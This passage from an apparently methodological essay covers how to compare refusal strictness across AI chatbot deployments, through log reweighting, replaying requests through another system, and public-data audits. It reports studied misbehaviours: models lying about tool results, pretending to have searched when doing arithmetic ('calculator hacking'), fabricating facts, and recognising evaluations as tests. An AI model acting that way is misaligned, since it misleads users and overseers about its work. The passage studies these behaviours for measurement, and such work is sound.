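Someone who mistook the two GPT-4.1-mini pools for two deployments would conclude that the second was eight times as strict. The pools' median risk scores were 0.40 and 0.52, so comparing requests within narrower score bands might remove part of the gap in refusal rates. The enriched pool also came from only 1,017 IP addresses, so a few persistent users could have raised its refusal rate a lot.

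GPT-4o-mini shows the opposite pattern, with more than three times the refusal rate in general traffic. But this difference almost disappears under the second judge, which labelled 82% of the 978 refusals as compliance and found some other refusals. Kireyev suspects that many of the disputed responses were soft refusals. GPT-4o's smaller gap also shrinks under the second judge, from 3.8 points to 0.9.

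The GPT-4.1-mini gap may have the same weakness. OpenAI's content filter rejected some of the first judge's calls, and WildGuard labelled those responses instead. Among the enriched-pool responses that both judges labelled, WildGuard labelled as refusals 38.5% of those the first judge labelled as answers. If the filter rejected more calls in the enriched pool than in general traffic, part of the eightfold difference comes from the change of judge.

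A GPT-4-Turbo snapshot from November 2023 provides cleaner evidence, because the two judges mostly agreed about it. Its refusal rate rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024, again among first messages that scored above 0.01. The snapshot never changed during that time, but someone who saw only that stratum would think OpenAI had made the model three times as strict.

Kireyev attributes the rise to a change in the prompts. A model that predicted refusals from a prompt's text and risk score ranked refused prompts above answered ones about 90% of the time. Adding the date of the conversation changed that figure by less than 0.1 percentage points. If OpenAI had tightened the policy while users kept sending the same prompts, adding the date should have improved the predictions. The argument is good but not conclusive, because the popular prompts change over time and a prompt's text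 therefore partly indicates when it was sent. A policy change that coincided with a change in popular prompts would be hard to detect this way. A more direct test would compare refusal rates on identical prompts sent in both months.

Even narrow bands of a risk score can mix very different requests. When Kireyev paired prompts sent to another model by score alone, one pair contained a request for Python code to "destroy world" and an exam question about compression of the facial nerve. Both scored about 0.012, but the model refused the first and answered the second.

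### Adjusting for the text itself

An observer can use more of the text by turning each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Kireyev's embedding has 1,024 numbers, and the risk score adds one more. Stratifying on all 1,025 is impractical because almost every request would be alone in its stratum, but reweighting doesn't need strata.

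The observer takes equal numbers of requests from both logs and trains a classifier to estimate p, the probability that a request with given features came from B. Each request in A's log then gets a weight of p / (1 − p), the odds that it came from B. This gives more weight to requests typical of B's users, so the weighted log resembles B's mix. In the running example, prohibited requests make up 2% of B's mix and 0.5% of A's, so p is 0.8 and the weight is 4. Borderline requests get a weight of 3.2 and ordinary ones about 0.93. A's refusals change from 97 to 90 for ordinary requests, from 500 to 1,600 for borderline ones and from 450 to 1,800 for prohibited ones. The total is 3,490 per 100,000 requests, the same as with direct standardisation.

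Small classifier errors can change extreme weights a lot. A request with p = 0.98 has a weight of 49, and one with p = 0.99 has a weight of 99, so an error of 0.01 in p can double the request's influence. Analysts summarise the loss of information with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For A's 100,000 requests in the running example, it is about 85,000, which is large enough.

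Even when the effective sample size is large, the standardised rate can depend heavily on a few requests. Suppose that some type of request makes up 5% of B's mix but only 10 of A's 100,000 requests. Each of the ten gets a weight of 500, and the effective sample size is still about 3,900, but A's refusal rate for that 5% of B's mix is estimated from only ten requests. One more refusal among them would raise the standardised rate by 0.5 points, about as much as the whole average policy effect between A and B. The number of requests that carry the largest weights is therefore worth checking alongside the effective sample size.

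The other approach is to model A's policy. The observer trains a model on A's log to predict whether A refuses a request, applies it to every request in B's log, and averages the predictions. This uses no extreme weights, but it fails if the model predicts badly for the kinds of request B receives.

Doubly robust estimation combines prediction and weighting. It averages the model's predictions over B's requests, then corrects that average by adding the weighted average error on A's requests, where the error is the actual outcome (1 for a refusal, 0 for an answer) minus the prediction. Suppose the model predicts that A refuses 15% of borderline requests, but the true rate is 20%. The average prediction over B's mix is 3.09%. The predictions are 5 points too low for borderline requests, which make up 2.5% of A's log and have a weight of 3.2 each, so the correction is 0.025 × 3.2 × 5 = 0.4 points.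 The total is 3.49%, which is A's true refusal rate on B's mix.

If the model is right but the weights are wrong, the model's errors average to zero in every stratum, so the correction vanishes and the estimate is again right. If both are wrong, the estimate is usually wrong. With a weight of 2 for borderline requests instead of 3.2, the example gives 3.34%. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to divide a change between two samples among several causes, and the Python library DoWhy includes the method. Analysts usually fit the models on one part of the log and apply them to another, so that the predictions can't simply repeat the outcomes used for fitting.

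### Requests that only one deployment receives

Every method so far needs overlap, meaning that both deployments must have received requests of each kind being compared. If A had received no prohibited requests, its log would not show how A treats them. Reweighting would have no prohibited requests from A to weight, and a model of A's policy would have to extrapolate from other requests, often with no sign of this in the output.

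The observer can still put limits on A's standardised rate. On B's mix, the ordinary and borderline strata contribute 1.69 points, and the prohibited stratum, at 2% of the mix, contributes between 0 and 2 points. A's standardised rate is therefore between 1.69% and 3.69%, a range that includes B's rate of 2.71%. Without an assumption about how A treats prohibited requests, the observer can't tell which policy would refuse more of B's requests.

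Adjusting for more features makes it more plausible that the observer has accounted for every relevant difference between the requests, but it also makes overlap harder to achieve, because it becomes easier to tell which deployment a request came from. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows that, in several settings, if the probability p has to stay away from 0 and 1, the average difference between the groups across all features has to approach zero as the number of features grows.

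With text the problem can be extreme. A's users might mention A's product name, or B's interface might add a standard heading to uploaded files. A classifier will use these clues and push p towards 0 or 1, even if neither clue affects refusal. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) addresses a similar problem in estimating how a text's tone affects its readers, since the text completely determines the tone. Its method trains a language model to predict the outcome under each condition, then adjusts only for those two predictions, which drops clues that don't affect the outcome.

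For refusals, this method would reduce each request to two numbers, the predicted chances that A and B would refuse it. A product name that affects neither prediction would drop out of the comparison. This removes only apparent failures of overlap. If B's users ask about protein design and A's never do, the model can't learn from A's log how A would respond.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, restrict the comparison to requests that are reasonably common in both logs. They designed their method to explain why a predictive model makes more errors in a new setting, but it can be applied to refusals instead. It builds a shared mix in which each request type's share is proportional to a × b / (a + b), where a and b are its shares in the two logs. A type missing from either log gets a share of zero.

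In the running example the shared mix is 95.3% ordinary, 3.9% borderline and 0.8% prohibited. The gap then divides into three steps:

- Moving from A's mix to the shared mix, under A's policy, adds 0.56 points.
- Switching from A's policy to B's, on the shared mix, subtracts 0.40 points.
- Moving from the shared mix to B's mix, under B's policy, adds 1.50 points.

The policy effect of −0.40 lies between the −0.27 on A's mix and the −0.79 on B's. The first and third steps are both mix effects, and Cai and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from how the total divides between them.

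With equal numbers of requests from each log, a request from A gets a weight proportional to p and a request from B gets a weight proportional to 1 − p. These weights also have an upper limit, unlike the odds, so a handful of requests can't dominate the estimate in the same way.

This method compares the deployments only on the types of request that both received, so it doesn't work if the two logs have none in common. If A received no prohibited requests, the policy effect would cover only ordinary and borderline ones, and all of B's refusals of prohibited requests would count toward the mix effect. B might be far more lenient than A on prohibited requests, and the policy effect would not reflect it. An observer who uses this method should report which requests the shared mix leaves out.

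### Where the risk score comes from

A risk score has to depend on the request alone. Suppose a judge reads the whole exchange and, influenced by the refusals, places every refused borderline request in the prohibited stratum. A refuses more borderline requests than B, so a larger part of A's borderline stratum is moved. Both deployments then appear to refuse no borderline requests, and the average policy effect shrinks from −0.53 to −0.15 points. The rest is counted in the mix effect, which makes a difference in policy look like a difference in users.

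Simpson made the general point in the paper behind his paradox. As Keiding and Clayton explain it, an analyst may adjust for causes but not for effects. Simpson imagined a pack of cards that a baby had played with, dirtying the red cards and the court cards most. Colour seems related to whether a card is a court card if the analyst looks only at the clean cards or only at the dirty ones. The sensible answer comes from the full pack, where the two are unrelated.

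Later messages in a conversation have the same problem, because an earlier refusal may have shaped them. Scoring only first messages, as Kireyev does, avoids this but leaves out any request that becomes risky only over several messages.

The score should also come from a judge that is independent of both policies. If the observer uses A's safety filter, every harmless request that the filter blocks by mistake will count as risky, so A will seem cautious for refusing such requests and B will seem lax for correctly answering them. Each stratum will also group requests that A treats much alike but B may not. If B refuses some kinds of request in a stratum and answers others, its refusal rate there will still depend on which kinds its users send.

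The scores in the RAW corpus come from OpenAI's moderation model, and the WildChat models are also OpenAI's, so the scores may not be fully independent of the policies and may share some of their blind spots. An observer can repeat the analysis with another developer's scores to see whether the policy effect changes.

### Differences that the logs do not record

Even a good score can't adjust for a difference in requests that the log doesn't record, so that difference looks like a difference in policy. Cai and colleagues demonstrated this problem with census data. They trained a model on people in West Virginia to predict who had a job, deliberately leaving out education, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. Their method attributed most of the loss, 6.3 points, to a changed relationship between people's characteristics and employment. In fact, people in Maryland had more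 education, and a new model trained on West Virginia data that included education reached 70% in Maryland.

For refusals, the missing feature might be an attached file or the earlier conversation. If A's users often attach working exploit code and the log records only their messages, A will look stricter than it is. Trying several estimation methods will not reveal the problem. Kireyev ran four, which mostly agreed, but noted that they all assume the recorded features are sufficient.

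The observer can calculate how large a hidden difference in the requests would have to be to explain the gap in refusal rates. In the running example, A refuses 20% of borderline requests and B refuses 12%. Suppose the two policies were identical, refusing 50% of borderline requests that came with exploit code and 5% of the others. Exploit code would then have to accompany a third of A's borderline requests and about 16% of B's. The observer could check this by obtaining the attachments for a few hundred requests from each deployment.

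Paul Rosenbaum's sensitivity bounds do the same without specifying the hidden feature. The observer pairs each request from A with a very similar one from B. Suppose there are 1,000 borderline pairs. Both deployments refused in 50 pairs, only A refused in 150, and only B refused in 70, which matches refusal rates of 20% for A and 12% for B. If the policies were equally strict and no hidden feature affected the comparison, the 220 pairs with different outcomes should split about evenly, and 150 to 70 would be very unlikely.

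A hidden feature might almost determine whether a request is refused, and in each pair A's request might be more likely to have it. Rosenbaum's Γ is the upper limit on the odds that A's request is the one with the feature. Γ = 1 means there is no hidden bias, and Γ = 2 allows odds of up to two to one. In this example, the difference between A and B stops being statistically significant at a Γ of about 1.7. Kireyev, applying the test to how users react to refusals, treats values of 3 or more as strong and values below 1.5 as only suggestive, so 1.7 would be weak evidence that B is more lenient. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If a few users sent many of the requests, the true threshold would be lower.

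## Replaying one deployment's requests through another model

Adjusting logged refusal rates can correct only for recorded features, and only where both deployments received similar requests. Replay avoids both limits. The observer sends requests that one deployment received to another deployment's system and counts its refusals. Both systems answer identical requests, so nobody has to sort the requests by risk or decide which features matter. The deployments also don't need to have received similar requests, because the second system can answer kinds of requests that its own users never send.

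The log does have to contain each request in full, including any attached files.

### The four cells

Here, r(X → Y) is the refusal rate when system X answers requests from deployment Y, and r(X) is the rate in X's own log. Two deployments give four combinations of system and requests, or cells. In the running example, a perfect replay would give the same four rates as standardisation, without using strata. The table compares these rates with those from a flawed replay, in which the observer forgot B's output filter and so lost a fifth of B's refusals.

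| | Perfect replay | Replay without B's output filter |
|---|---|---|
| r(A → A) | 1.05% | 1.05% |
| r(B → A) | 0.77% | 0.62% |
| r(A → B) | 3.49% | 3.49% |
| r(B → B) | 2.71% | 2.16% |
| Policy effect on A's requests, r(B → A) − r(A → A) | −0.27 points | −0.43 points |
| Policy effect on B's requests, r(B → B) − r(A → B) | −0.79 points | −1.33 points |

The mix effect under A's policy is r(A → B) − r(A → A), or +2.44 points. The observer can average either effect over the two mixes as before.

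The cells r(A → A) and r(B → B) test the replay, since the logs already show how each system answered its own users. Comparing only r(B → A) with A's log would have overstated B's leniency by more than half, with no sign of a mistake. Running B's system on B's own requests reveals the problem, because the replay gives a refusal rate of 2.16%, compared with 2.71% in the log.

The totals can also agree by accident, if the replay has too many refusals on one subject and too few on another. A finer check compares the log and the replay request by request. In a faithful replay, the logged answer and the new answer are two draws from the same policy, so some pairs will differ by chance. But within each subject, refusals that appear only in the log should be about as common as refusals that appear only in the replay.

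An operator can often fill only two of the cells. If A's operator sends its own requests to B's system through an API, it has r(A → A) and r(B → A), which is enough to decide whether to switch. But it can't check r(B → B) against B's log, so it has to assume that the API behaves like B's deployment.

### Earlier uses in news and advertising

Replay became popular as a way to test recommendation systems. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) outlined the method. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), Li, Chu and colleagues analysed it and checked it against live traffic. Their log came from visitors to Yahoo!'s front page who were shown randomly chosen articles. To evaluate a new algorithm, they checked which article it would have shown on each logged visit. They kept the visit if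 the visitor had actually seen that article and discarded it otherwise.

When there are K articles to choose from, the random pick matches the algorithm's choice with probability 1/K for every visitor. The matching visits are therefore a fair sample, and collecting T of them takes K × T logged visits on average. Yahoo!'s log had about 40 million events, with about 20 articles available at any moment, which leaves roughly two million usable events for a given algorithm. Li and colleagues estimated click rates this way, and their estimates were very close to the live rates on each of the ten days.

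They had to discard so much data because nobody knows whether visitors would have clicked on articles they never saw. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of Bing's advertising system, gives the general condition for replay. It works if the analyst knows every step between the part of the system that changes and the outcome of interest. An image classifier meets this condition because the analyst can run a new classifier on old labelled images and count the errors. If the outcome depends on how people react, the analyst has to randomise part of the system and reweight the results.

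Measuring refusals is more like the image classifier case, because the observer can run B's system on A's requests and see whether it refuses. Every logged request is usable, and no user has to react. The replay could not show whether users would have left after a refusal from B.

Old requests can also become outdated. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) objected that replay is far from unbiased for news, where articles stay active for a few hours to two days and attract fewer clicks as they age. Similarly, the meaning of a chatbot request can change after the user sends it. Details of a software flaw may be more dangerous before the vendor fixes it than a year later, and a system with web search will find different pages during replay.

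### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The largest published replay of chatbot traffic is from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave before anybody used it. Their method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages uniformly from a recent deployment. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
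2. Let the new model write the next response, in an environment as close to the real one as possible.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind and measure how often it occurs. This frequency is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real traffic and compare.

The study covered four deployments of "Thinking" models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It used a GPT-5 grader to detect 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly involved misleading the user, such as by inventing a tool's result.

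One test compared how well the simulation and a set of adversarial prompts predicted whether real rates of disallowed content would rise or fall from one model to the next. The adversarial prompts were real prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the adversarial prompts did so in 7 of 13.

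The gap is partly due to one category, extremism. In the three extremism cases out of 13, the adversarial prompts produced no unsafe answers from any model and so predicted no change. Williams and colleagues counted these ties as misses. Without extremism the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10, a much weaker result. The ties do show a weakness of small adversarial test sets, which can't detect a change in behavior they never elicit.

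The forecast rates were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of 1.5-fold. But for GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level worked about as well. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. A replay adds its own errors, so it is mainly useful when rates have changed substantially.

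That average also depends heavily on a few common categories. The simulation was most accurate for lying about tools, with a predicted rate of 198 cases per 100,000 responses against a real rate of 207, up from 65 under the previous model. It was least accurate for fabricated facts, with a predicted rate of 127 against a real rate of 322, not far above the previous model's 268. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average.

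Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and forecasts in advance, but changed some of the numbers later. They filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. On 20 April, after the release but before seeing the results, they replaced these with forecasts from a more realistic pipeline. After seeing the results, they found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. An implementation error had made the adversarial prompts look less accurate than they were, and a transcription error had put the previous rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 268.

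| Version | Better than the previous model's rate? | Better than adversarial prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the results | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The paper reports all three versions and cautions against treating the final 0.047 as confirmatory. None of the versions supports the claim that the simulation beats the previous model's rate overall. There is moderate evidence, based on nine categories, that the simulation beats adversarial prompts.

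### Changed requests and unfaithful replays

A forecast can fail because users of the new model send different requests, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the real system. The cells separate the two. For GPT-5.4, the forecast came from r(5.4 → 5.2), where r now stands for a rate of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues later also ran GPT-5.4 on its own users' requests, which gave r(5.4 → 5.4). The total error is then a product of two ratios:

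r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

The first bracket compares the real deployment's results with a replay of the same requests, so it measures how inaccurate the replay is. The second compares two replays by the same model, so it measures how much the requests changed. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The largest errors came mostly from unfaithful replay. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. With a perfectly faithful replay, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one serving real users,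 which they say they have since fixed.

Differences between requests can still matter in other comparisons. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 served the same product a few months apart, presumably to many of the same people. Deployments with different purposes can have far less similar requests. In the running example, a perfect replay of A's requests through B's system gives a refusal rate of 0.77%, while B's real rate is 2.71%. As a forecast of B's rate, the replay would be too low by a factor of 3.5 because of the request mix alone. The study's own forecasts also got worse when it replayed older public conversations instead of recent ChatGPT traffic.

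When comparing strictness, though, the policy effect compares two systems on the same requests, and the mix effect accounts for the difference between the deployments' requests, so that difference isn't an error. Unfaithful replay, the larger of OpenAI's two sources of error, matters more here because it distorts the policy effect unless it changes both systems' refusal rates equally.

The study measured misbehaviour, not refusals, so its relevance to refusals is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. A grader can judge both from a single response, and several of the misbehaviour categories consist of answering requests that the model should have refused. Refusals are also more common than most of these misbehaviours, so they need smaller samples. However, many refusals come from filters outside the model, and a replay can easily miss those. The closest precedent for refusals is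 Sharma and colleagues' comparison of a system with and without classifiers on one deployment's requests, which measured the 0.38-point increase.

### Rebuilding the system

A replay should run A's requests with B's system prompt, filters and routing instead of A's. The system prompt is an exception in deployments that sell API access. Each developer writes their own and sends it with the request, so the replay should keep it.

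The replay has to use the versions that were running when the requests were logged. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026 without changing the model's name. Somebody who replayed July's biology requests in September would have found far fewer fallbacks than July's log contained, and might have blamed the replay. If the old version is no longer available, the replay can still compare two current systems on old requests, but it can't measure how strict the policy was in July.

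Outside observers often can't control which model version they test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* notes that eight of the study's nine model names didn't refer to a fixed version, so anyone who repeats the experiment will test whatever the provider is serving at the time. The observer should run each request through both systems within a short period, so that an update is less likely to affect only one of them.

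Replaying requests at a different temperature, the sampling setting that controls how random a model's answers are, can also change the refusal rate. Kireyev found that the WildChat service had used the default temperature of 1.0 in at least 99.6% of the conversations in each group studied. The other source of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M, let users adjust the temperature and did not record their choices, so nobody can reproduce those conditions exactly.

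A replay could also differ from real use in ways the model can detect, and a model may refuse more or less than usual when it detects a test. For OpenAI's replay, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations as tests or real traffic. It labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. For conventional evaluations, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% as tests.

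Tools are the hardest part to rebuild. An agent may make hundreds of calls to search engines, code repositories and other services, and each result affects what it does next. Those services have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on the live services could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

OpenAI used another language model to simulate tool responses for about 120,000 internal sessions with its coding agent, Codex. The simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only versions of network services. A GPT-5.4 judge then had to identify the real session in pairs of one real and one simulated session. It chose the simulated session in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these aids and in 49.5% when the simulator had all of them, close to the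 50% expected from guessing.

This shows that one judge couldn't tell the sessions apart, and the researchers had tuned the simulator against that judge over eight rounds. More relevant evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports that the replayed misbehaviour rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". For refusals, counting only those that come before the first tool call avoids much of the difficulty, but it leaves out agents that start a task and then refuse to finish it.

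### Conversations that another model helped write

Most replays stop after one response because the user's next message was a reply to the old model and may make no sense after a different answer. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. A single response is enough to measure strictness on a fixed request, but not how users would have adapted to the new system.

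A subtler problem is that A's earlier answers in a conversation may influence B's. When B's system answers the fifth message of a conversation from A, it sees four answers that A wrote, perhaps including a refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that after refusing a large request, some models became more willing to grant a smaller version of it and others less willing, depending on the model family. Those models had written the refusals themselves, so another model's refusal may have a different effect.

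With all four cells, part of this distortion can cancel. Suppose an unfamiliar history adds 0.1 points to either system's refusal rate. B's rate on A's requests rises, so the policy effect there changes from −0.27 to −0.17. A's rate on B's requests also rises, so the policy effect there changes from −0.79 to −0.89. The average of the two effects is still −0.53. If the two systems react in opposite directions, as the door-in-the-face results suggest they might, the errors add up instead.

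A more reliable check is to calculate the policy effect separately for first messages, which have no history from either model. If the effect is similar for first and later messages of the same kind, the old model's answers in the conversation history probably matter little. If the effect differs, the comparison on first messages is cleaner, but it doesn't cover later ones.

### Choosing which requests to replay

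Replaying only the requests that A refused makes almost any other system look lenient, even though most of the requests left out are harmless. A refuses a borderline request only 20% of the time, so a borderline request among A's refusals is there partly by chance, and A would probably answer it on a second attempt.

In the running example, B would answer about 58% of the requests that A had refused, but A would also answer about 52% of them if it received them again. This assumes that requests in a stratum are alike and that each answer is a fresh draw. An observer who compared B's new answers with A's logged refusals would attribute all of the 58% to B's policy, when most of it is due to chance. The observer should therefore sample requests without regard to how either system answered them, most simply by sampling uniformly.

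If refusals are rare, the observer can oversample requests likely to be informative and then weight the results. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) did this to compare labels of harmful conversations. For each category, the researchers took 200 conversations that a pipeline had flagged and 1,000 others, then reweighted them to match the category's share of real traffic, which was 0.88% for harassment. A uniform sample would have needed about 23,000 conversations to include 200 cases of harassment.

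A risk score can guide the oversampling without the problems it causes in adjusted logs. The observer samples at random within each risk group and knows each group's share of the log, so a poor score only makes the estimate less precise. The score still must not use A's answer, because that would bring back the selection problem.

### How many requests are enough

Both systems should answer the same sampled requests, because this removes the chance differences between two separate samples. What counts is then the requests that exactly one system refuses. Let D be their share of all requests, and d the difference between the two refusal rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the observer needs about

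n = 7.85 × (D − d²) / d²

requests. The table applies this to the running example. D depends on how the refusals coincide, so there are two paired rows. In one, each answer is an independent draw with its stratum's probability. In the other, B refuses only requests that A also refuses.

| Design | A's requests | B's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples for the two systems | 18,900 each | 7,600 each |
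| Paired, answers drawn independently | 9,800 | 3,500 |
| Paired, B refuses only what A refuses | 2,900 | 1,000 |

Pairing at least halves the number of requests needed in this example. The comparison also needs roughly a third as many requests when they come from B instead of A, because more of B's are borderline, and the two policies disagree most on borderline requests. With A's requests and independent draws, oversampling would reduce the 9,800 to about 2,900 (roughly 2,080 ordinary, 710 borderline and 130 prohibited). All these figures assume independent requests, so they are too low if many requests come from the same conversations.

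Replay results should be read with randomness in mind, because a model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on another. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, received both refusals and answers over five runs at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness. At temperature 1, the range was 12% to 24%. Some of these differences were errors by the judge that classified the responses. Kireyev found the same inconsistency in real logs, where a model refused some prompts and answered exact duplicates of them.

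If both systems answered 10,000 of A's requests once each, with independent draws, A alone would refuse about 60 of them and B alone about 33. A split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if the policies were equally strict, so it is good evidence that A is stricter. But the 33 refusals by B alone are entirely due to chance, because in this example B is less likely than A to refuse each request. Somebody who read those 33 one by one would wrongly conclude that B is stricter on them.

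Sending each request several times shows which disagreements persist, but it is a less efficient way to estimate the overall difference. With five answers per request from each system, the observer would need about 2,100 requests instead of 9,800, but each system would have to give slightly more answers, 10,500 in total. If the systems always treated a given request the same way, repeats would add nothing. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* likewise found that its precision depended more on the number of different items than on repeats. A sensible compromise is to send most requests once and repeat a random subsample, along with the requests on which the systems disagreed. The observer should use the repeats of those disagreements only to interpret them, because those requests were selected by their answers.

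With repeats, the observer can average each system's answers to a request, take the difference between the two averages, and apply a sign-flip test across requests. If the policies were the same, each difference would be as likely to favour A as B. A program randomly reverses the signs of these differences many times and counts how often their average is at least as large as the observed one.

Rare kinds of refusal need much larger samples. The observer needs about 3/p requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal of a kind that occurs with probability p. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, use this rule when they note that 100,000 samples will probably reveal a behaviour with a rate of 0.003%. A refusal that occurs once in 50,000 requests would take about 150,000 requests to detect with the same 95% chance.

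One case is rarely enough to recognise a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice a new kind of misbehaviour in their audit only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, their detection threshold was 0.00286%, or 20 expected cases. By the same standard, detecting the refusal that occurs once in 50,000 requests would take a million requests.

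### Requests that the replay leaves out

OpenAI's replay covered only part of ChatGPT's traffic. It excluded users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as Temporary Chats, employees, Enterprise customers, the API and Codex. For technical reasons, it also excluded conversations with attachments. The internal Codex sessions were a separate experiment.

These exclusions could matter more for refusals than for most behaviours. People may choose a temporary chat because their question is sensitive, and an attachment can be the reason for a refusal. Comparing r(A → A) with A's log doesn't reveal the effect of the exclusions if the observer applies them to the log too, as OpenAI did. The observer can check for it without a replay by calculating the logged refusal rate of the excluded traffic. If that rate is much higher than the rate for the remaining traffic, the policy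 effect may not apply to the deployment as a whole.

Privacy measures can also change the requests. OpenAI automatically removed identifying information before the replay. If a user asks for a private person's home address and the software replaces the name with a placeholder, the new system may answer a request it would otherwise have refused. If its privacy rules allow, an operator could estimate this effect by running its own system on the original and edited versions of the same requests.

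Privacy is also the main obstacle to filling all four cells when the deployments belong to different companies. As Sheahan and Carroll point out, AI companies can't share private conversations with one another. A business that uses two providers can replay its own requests through both, if its contracts and its users' consent permit it. Other outsiders need another source of requests, such as public collections of conversations.

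## Comparing strictness from outside, without the logs

Most people who want to compare two deployments don't have either operator's logs. They can still send both systems the same requests and count the refusals. Choosing the requests is hard because the policy effect depends on the mix, and an outsider doesn't know what either deployment's users send.

### Replaying public conversations

The closest substitute for a private log is a public collection of real conversations, which an outsider can replay through both systems much as an operator replays its own logs. WildChat is one such collection. It contains chats from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to have their conversations published.

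Williams and colleagues tested how well WildChat stands in for recent ChatGPT traffic. They replayed 100,000 random WildChat conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and used the results to predict how often each kind of misbehaviour had occurred among ChatGPT users. The average error was 2.44-fold, against 1.75-fold when they replayed recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

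This score is modest, but comparing strictness is easier than forecasting. A change in users' requests since 2024 could make the forecasts less accurate, but it would not affect a comparison of two systems on the same WildChat requests. It is uncertain whether the result of that comparison also holds for the current mix of requests.

WildChat may well be a poor substitute for the logs when comparing agents. In a similar test on five models, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, than in the others. A few categories with very low rates could inflate this ratio, but poor results are unsurprising given what WildChat contains. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so they can't show how readily two coding agents refuse.

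Both tests measured misbehaviour, so nobody knows how accurate WildChat is for refusals. Sheahan and Carroll ran a comparison that would be easy to adapt. They sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four AI labs and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response contained anything misaligned. When they changed the judge to o3, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models switched order. An outsider could use the judge to identify refusals instead. In the running example, 10,000 of A's requests would be just about enough to detect that A is stricter than B.

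The public version of WildChat also leaves out content that moderation software flagged, as Kireyev notes, and this includes many of the requests that matter most. Suppose a similar filter removed all the prohibited requests and half of the borderline ones from B's mix. A's policy would refuse 0.95% of the remaining requests and B's would refuse 0.56%. The difference is 0.39 points, about half the 0.79 points on the full mix. A restricted version of WildChat keeps the flagged content, so it is the better choice for outsiders who can get access to it.

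### Matched-prompt audits

An auditor can instead write the prompts and vary one detail at a time. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on disputed content decisions at Meta, did this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) to find out whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism.

The study used seven prompt templates: two requests for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three for a yes-or-no opinion, and two for a justification of violence or a joke about it. It applied each template to four targets (a named leader, an office, an institution and the government in general) in each of ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or rarely enforce them. Running each prompt five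 times on each of ten models made 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced a response.

The models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. They refused 41% of requests for opinions and more than 90% of violent requests in each group.

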